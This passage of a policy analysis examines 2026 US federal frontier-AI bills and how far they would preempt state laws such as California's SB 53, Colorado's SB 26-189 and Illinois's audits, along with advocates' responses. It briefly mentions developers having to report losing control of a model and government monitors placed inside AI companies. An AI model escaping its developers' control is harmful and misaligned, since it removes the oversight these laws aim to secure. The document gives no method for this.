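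The new bill sets duties by a developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published framework; yearly audit of whether it follows the framework |
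| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

Several of these duties go further than SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a vague framework would no longer satisfy the law. Developers would also have to report losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which California did not consider reportable under SB 53.

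The bill also adds the enforcement that Bullock had found missing. A verification organization would have to judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

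#### Preemption by function

The July bill dropped the distinction between development and deployment. It would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits or verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

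Under this test, California could not enforce SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and model reports and to report incidents, and Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement. California could probably keep SB 53's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, which are not among the three areas.

Colorado's SB 26-189 would survive because its disclosures concern decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, not catastrophic risk, so the ban does not cover it. The bill's exception for state rules on deployers applies only if those rules impose no duties on developers over how they build, train, test or release models, but Colorado's law does not need an exception from a ban that does not cover it. Idaho's chatbot law would survive for the same reason, and the bill also protects laws on harm to minors.

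| State law | June draft, Bullock's reading | June draft, narrower reading | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and reports | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Almost certainly falls | Mostly survives | Survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| California AB 2013, on training data | Falls | At least partly falls | Survives |

The change helped consumer laws much more than frontier laws. Tennessee's felony law would probably survive the July bill too. That would be a gap if Congress mainly wanted to stop one state from dictating how companies build AI, because the Tennessee law is one of the best examples.

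#### What the July wording leaves unclear

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws", and the meaning of "new" could lead to a lawsuit. SB 53 would remain in force if "new" means adopted after the federal act, but would lose most of its force if "new" means anything beyond what federal law requires. The sponsors' summary supports the second meaning, as does the bill's ban on *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them. Adding a cutoff date to the bill's text would settle which meaning applies.

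The bill might also have the odd effect of blocking SB 53 while allowing much stricter state laws. It would block the independent testing that Governor Newsom's advisers recommended in November. But they also recommended shutdown orders and limits on AI-designed AI, which California might still be able to adopt because they do not clearly fall under transparency, audits or incident reporting, the areas the bill preempts. Developers would probably argue that such powers obstruct the federal system of emergency orders, which would make this a dispute over implied preemption. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for *federal* officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule does not mention states.

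### How advocates responded

Groups that work on present harms and groups that work on future harms both opposed the June draft. They included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups. More than 200 state lawmakers also opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected preempting state laws in return. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, according to Roll Call. He added that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

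ARI is a safety group that uses consumer laws to defend frontier ones. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* discusses civil rights, labor, children and artists before it mentions frontier risk. It argues that only developers have the training data and records needed to find out why a model discriminated, and that nobody can fix a biased model after it leaves the developer. States that could regulate only deployers would therefore be regulating companies that cannot solve the problem.

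ARI is right about the records but overstates the rest. An employer can stop using a biased tool, change its cutoff score or have a person review its decisions, and some deployers fine-tune their own models. But an employer that buys a tool usually cannot tell which training data made it favor men, and may be unable to correct the cause. The June draft would have made it hard for a state to require vendors to find and correct such causes before release.

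Support grew after the sponsors narrowed the preemption. Bullock and Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, praised the July bill. Capitol Releases quotes similar praise from Fathom, which wants a competitive market in independent verification, and from the Alliance for a Better Future, which called the bill one of the strongest efforts yet at a federal framework.

The June draft's wide scope gave civil-rights and children's groups a reason to fight it, as the moratorium had a year earlier. In July, a leading frontier-safety group accepted preemption of the state frontier laws it had helped pass, because it thought the federal replacement was better. That did not require consumer advocates to abandon those laws, so it is only partly right that consumer laws protected frontier laws in June and stopped being useful in July.

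The Leadership Conference's position on the July bill would be more revealing than its opposition in June, because by July Congress had removed nearly all of the threat to state civil-rights laws. If the coalition still opposed the bill, it was probably defending state frontier laws or holding out for federal rules on discrimination. Support or silence would suggest that its alliance with ARI depended on a shared threat.

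### The case for one-to-one preemption

The July bill comes close to one-to-one preemption, in which Congress creates a federal counterpart for every state duty it displaces. A national rule on incident reports would replace the state rules, while Colorado would keep its notices for job applicants.

The main attraction of this approach is that the public gets a similar protection for each one it loses. Companies get a single national rule, and the federal government may also be better at enforcing it. Bullock also thinks that, because child-safety laws have powerful supporters, it makes no sense to trade those laws away for a bill that does nothing for children. He predicted in early July that if the sponsors clearly limited preemption to frontier laws, most of the AI safety community would drop its opposition, as would groups such as child-safety advocates. Encode's response fits his prediction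 about the AI safety community.

However, the July bill would remove some state duties without replacing them. Suppose a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI over three years. SB 53 requires it to publish a frontier AI framework. The federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, yet California could no longer enforce SB 53's requirement. The bill would also stop states from imposing these duties on developers whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although the federal duties would not apply to them. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the duties to them.

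#### Future state laws

Bullock worried most that the June draft would block laws states had not yet written. He expects AI's risks to grow and become harder to deny, so states might pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A federal limit on state laws could therefore keep a framework designed for 2026 in place while the technology kept changing.

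If the July bill's preemption had become law in late 2025, Illinois could not have added audits to California's model in summer 2026. Newsom asked for stronger rules only a year after he signed SB 53, which also suggests that states' ambitions change quickly.

The July bill reduces this problem by blocking state action in only three areas and making Commerce review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year. But it also worsens the problem because its preemption has no end date. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, which would have forced Congress to check whether the exchange was working. Combining the July bill's narrower scope with a short expiry date would have answered Bullock's concern better than either version did.

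#### Losing the federal half of the exchange

A court could strike down the new federal duties and leave the ban on state laws in place. When judges find part of a statute unconstitutional, they usually try to keep the rest. The July bill's preemption section does not make the ban depend on the federal duties surviving, so developers could end up with neither federal nor state rules.

How much states would lose through preemption depends on why the federal duty failed. xAI's argument that compelled disclosure violates free speech would apply to Congress as much as to California. If courts struck down a federal framework requirement on that ground, they would probably strike down SB 53's too, so California would have lost little through preemption. The loss would be much greater if the defect were specific to the federal system. A court might decide, for example, that Congress had given private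 verification organizations too much government power. Illinois could probably have kept its own audits after such a ruling, but not if federal preemption remained in force.

Weak enforcement could have the same result without a lawsuit. Opted-in state attorneys general could sue developers under the July bill, which is a useful safeguard. But they would have to wait if the US attorney general was already suing over the same violations, and they could not write the minimum standards for frameworks if Commerce did a poor job. Congress could reduce the risk by letting states enforce their own laws again whenever the matching federal duty was blocked, repealed or overdue.

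#### No federal protection from discrimination

For civil-rights groups, one-to-one preemption preserves Colorado's law without adding to it. A worker in a state without such a law would get no new protection from a biased hiring tool. The June draft included some measures for workers, such as requiring employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, but the July bill left them out.

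The bill could also make a later civil-rights law harder to pass. AI developers want a national frontier standard, so their opponents can ask for federal rules on discrimination in return. Once developers had the standard, they would have less reason to accept those rules. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a separate AI civil-rights bill, which would have to pass on its own.

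This puts the interests of safety and civil-rights advocates in conflict. A safety group might reasonably accept the July bill because it thinks catastrophic risk urgently needs federal oversight. A civil-rights group could agree about the risk and still see the bill as a missed opportunity. The conflict comes from Congress's choice of what to put in the bill, and would exist even if no state had passed a consumer AI law.

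### The opposite bargain

Congress could also do the reverse and displace state consumer laws while keeping state frontier laws. None of the main frontier bills of 2026 would do this. The nearest thing to a proposal is the framework the America First Policy Institute wanted, which would probably spare much of SB 53. But it would displace only some consumer laws, such as discrimination laws like Colorado's, and would spare many chatbot laws.

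The FTC's theory of preemption and the lawsuit against Colorado that the Justice Department joined would likewise hurt discrimination laws much more than frontier laws. But the Trump administration has criticized both kinds, so it seems to be choosing easier targets rather than offering to protect SB 53.

If the main problem were the patchwork of state laws, it would make more sense to replace the consumer laws and spare the frontier laws. Nearly all the state AI laws that bind private companies are consumer laws, and replacing them with national rules could simplify compliance for hospitals, landlords and employers across the country. The three frontier laws are nearly identical, and replacing them would help only a handful of developers.

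Members of Congress have other reasons to start with frontier laws. Catastrophic risk involves national security, where the case for federal control is strongest. Replacing state consumer laws would also require Congress to write rules for many industries or leave people unprotected, and the reaction to the moratorium had shown how many groups would object to leaving them unprotected. The popularity of consumer laws may therefore have pushed Congress toward a narrower bill aimed at frontier laws, which would be a less obvious way for consumer laws to hurt frontier ones. Evidence of a deliberate choice would appear in the sponsors' negotiations, but their public statements do not describe one.

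### From a ceiling to a floor

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

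By December the main proposals had shifted from limiting how strict state laws could be to setting a federal minimum. Transformer compared three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Even if federal law sets only a minimum standard, a state law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose Congress required developers to report every loss of control within 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but its law covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. A developer would have to report every incident to the federal government within 15 days, and would also have to notify New York within 72 hours if someone was killed or injured. That is more complicated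 than a single rule, but a company could easily comply with both.

Trahan's revision would no longer preempt stronger state laws but, according to Transformer, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is more demanding. Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on November 19. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

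Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them.

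The November midterms made a federal floor more likely. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result therefore does not show what voters nationally think of preemption.

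Party control alone would not settle the question. Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote both versions that would have preempted state frontier laws, and Maloy, a Republican, supports a federal floor. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature unless supporters can override a veto. He has wanted a single federal standard since 2025, so preemption could easily return as a condition of his signature.
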